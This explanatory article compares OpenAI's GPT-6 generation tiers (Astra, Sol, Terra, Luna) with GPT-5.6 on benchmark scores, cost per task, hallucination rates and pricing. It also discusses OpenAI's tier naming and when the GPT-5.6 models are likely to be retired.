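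This left little reason to use GPT-5.6 Terra in the API. On version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Sol at max effort scored about six points higher than Terra at max effort and cost $1.05 per task, compared with Terra's $1.40.

GPT-6 Astra greatly widened OpenAI's price range. In July, the most expensive GPT-5.6 model cost five times as much per token as the cheapest. By the end of September, GPT-6 Astra cost 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

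### Were the new Sol and Luna better than the old ones?

GPT-6 Sol was slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol overall and much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it a week later and brought a larger gain. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) compares the models at max effort. The table combines its figures with the company's earlier results.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Hallucination rate |
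|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $1.99 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $1.05 | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 51% |

GPT-6 Sol's cost per task fell by 47% and its token prices by 50%, so the saving came almost entirely from the price cut. A one-point gain on an index like this is too small to mean much. The drop in the hallucination rate is much larger, which matters to anyone relying on the model for facts, because GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined to answer a question it couldn't answer correctly.

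OpenAI's results were mixed, although the company presented them as a clear improvement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) summarises the announcement. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.4% at max effort on Agents' Last Exam, the test of long professional jobs, compared with the 53.6% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol three weeks earlier. In conversations where users had flagged a mistake, GPT-6 Sol made about half as many errors as its predecessor.

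On DeepSWE, GPT-6 Sol scored 68.8% at max effort, almost four points below the 72.7% that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its announcement, OpenAI compared the new score with Claude Fable 5's 69.9% and stressed that GPT-6 Sol cost about 80% less. GPT-6 Sol also scored 60.5% on the offline version of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra results. OpenAI ran that test at xhigh rather than max and may have scored it differently, so this comparison is less reliable than the first. A team that used GPT-5.6 Sol for long coding jobs had good reason to run its own tests before switching.

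There is less evidence about Luna. OpenAI says GPT-6 Luna at higher effort levels matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the flagged conversations at about a hundredth of the cost. Luna's tokens cost one-fortieth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's did at the time, so it must also have used fewer tokens or saved more through caching.

Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, was more critical. It reported that the only independent measurement available at launch showed no real change for Sol and a decline for Luna, and called the release a price cut presented as a model launch. Artificial Analysis' one-point gain for Sol supports the post's view of that model. Luna may well have become better at avoiding factual errors and worse at other things, and many customers would accept that at half the price. But customers who need Luna to be as capable as before can't assume the new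 version matches the old one.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol soon after GPT-6 Sol, probably before most customers had finished testing the earlier model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12 points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and harder test of command-line work, and answered more factual questions correctly, but its presentations looked slightly worse.

It also cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, even though their standard token prices were the same and it wrote 10–30% more output tokens. The saving must therefore have come from input. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input, to $0.10 per million tokens, and agents reread a lot of cached text.

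Astra's lead over Sol nearly disappeared within four weeks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index for less than a quarter of the cost. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh effort scored one point higher than Astra for less than 15% of the cost. Sol scored three points lower at max, the highest effort level, than at xhigh.

OpenAI widened the gap again on 17 November, at least in professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Its standard token prices were only 20% lower, so it must also have used far fewer tokens, though cached input that cost 60% less would explain some of the saving.

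The two tiers remained close in coding. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI said many of its employees used Sol as their default. The GPT-5.6 tiers had also been closest in coding, so programmers have had the least reason to pay for the top tier in both generations.

Early users were less enthusiastic about GPT-6.2 than the scores suggested. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes complaints that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that it still had work to do. The complaints are also relevant to the claims about cost, because an agent that stops early can look cheap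 per task.

### Terra's return

For 34 days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI's newest models were Astra, Sol and Luna. A developer could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had ended the Terra tier. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained why there was no GPT-6 Terra.

The simplest explanation is that Sol had taken Terra's place. A GPT-6 Terra at the old Terra's price would have cost at least as much as GPT-6 Sol. To be useful, a new Terra had to be much cheaper, and there was a wide price gap for it to fill, because GPT-6 Luna cost one-twentieth as much as Sol.

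According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, the new model costs half as much as either GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Terra's output price fell by slightly more than half, from $12 to $5. Terra also cost half as much as Sol in July, but both are now much cheaper. At $1 for input and $5 for output, GPT-6.1 Terra costs slightly less than Luna did when GPT-5.6 launched.

Terra also has a more specific purpose than before. OpenAI promotes it for operating a computer, understanding images and writing clearly, and gives the example of reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. Computer use had been one of GPT-5.6 Terra's weaker areas compared with Sol. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.1 Terra* lists the same context window and effort levels as the GPT-5.6 models, so developers could still choose any effort level from none to max.

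On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort scored 15 points more than GPT-5.6 Terra and cost about a third as much. OpenAI says this puts it on a par with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.3%. If so, GPT-5.6 Terra scored only about 44% at medium effort, well below the 50.4% OpenAI published in July. The old Terra probably needed more effort to reach its best score, so the gain would be smaller if each model ran at its best setting. It is still a large improvement for a model at half the price.

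OpenAI published Terra's safety results as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so it evidently regards GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 as one family. That makes Terra more a late member of the GPT-6 line than the start of a new one.

### Did the tiers prove durable?

OpenAI had promised tiers that would last and could advance separately, and the second part of that promise clearly held. By late November, the newest models in the four tiers had three different version numbers: 6.2 for Astra and Sol, 6.1 for Terra, and 6 for Luna. OpenAI could replace Sol after a week without changing Luna, and release GPT-6.1 Sol while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the old naming scheme, a small GPT-6.1 with no main GPT-6.1 would have looked strange.

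The names Sol, Terra and Luna also lasted, and the tiers stayed in the same order. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, Terra for GPT-5 mini and Luna for GPT-5 nano. By mid-November, OpenAI had changed these to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. It didn't recommend Astra as a replacement for any of the old models, even for GPT-5 Pro, for which it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol in pro mode.

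Sol was OpenAI's best model in July, but by September it was second-best. The new top model had a different name and cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did at its discounted price.

OpenAI could have kept the names at their old ranks by calling Astra "GPT-6 Sol" and GPT-6 Sol "GPT-6 Terra". The same price list would then have shown a steep increase for Sol, while Terra's input price stayed the same and its output price fell by 17%. With the names it chose, OpenAI could announce that Sol had become 50% cheaper. These names made the price changes look better, but there is no evidence that OpenAI chose them for that reason.

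OpenAI's names also make sense if a tier is a level of ability, as its phrase "capability tiers" suggests. GPT-6 Sol was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was more capable than either. Customers who had chosen Sol because it was good enough for a job therefore got nearly the same ability for half the price. This reading became harder to defend a week later, when GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched Astra.

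On balance, OpenAI kept its promise, which did not include Sol staying on top. But the same announcement called Sol the flagship, which encouraged people to assume it would. The names now work best as names of product lines. Of two models released at about the same time, the one from the higher tier is stronger, but a newer model from a lower tier can match an older one from a higher tier, as GPT-6.1 Terra did on Agents' Last Exam.

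OpenAI doesn't always match old and new models by tier. When it removed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from Codex in August, it told users to replace them with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each replacement was one tier lower than the one OpenAI recommended for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Terra had launched at the same price as GPT-5.4.

### Can people still use GPT-5.6?

All three GPT-5.6 models were still available in the API in late November 2026, with no retirement date. OpenAI's deprecation page did not list any of them in mid-November, and endoflife.date, a community-edited site that tracks software support periods, still listed all three as active on 26 November.

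OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it can act faster for safety or legal reasons. If it announced in early December 2026 that it would retire GPT-5.6, developers could expect to keep the models until about June 2027. Among other recent models, GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-5.4 nano for just over a year when it is shut down on 1 April 2027. If GPT-5.6 lasted about as long, OpenAI would shut it down between about July and November 2027.

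OpenAI was still moving developers onto GPT-5.6 in the autumn. On 28 September it shut down babbage-002 and davinci-002, the last descendants of the GPT-3 engines, and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for both.

In early December, OpenAI's help page also still listed GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in Chat and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex.

The six-month rule covers only the API. OpenAI gave Codex users one month's notice before it removed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, which remained available to people who connected Codex to the API with their own key. A team that relies on GPT-5.6 in Codex could therefore lose access much sooner than a developer who uses the model through the API.
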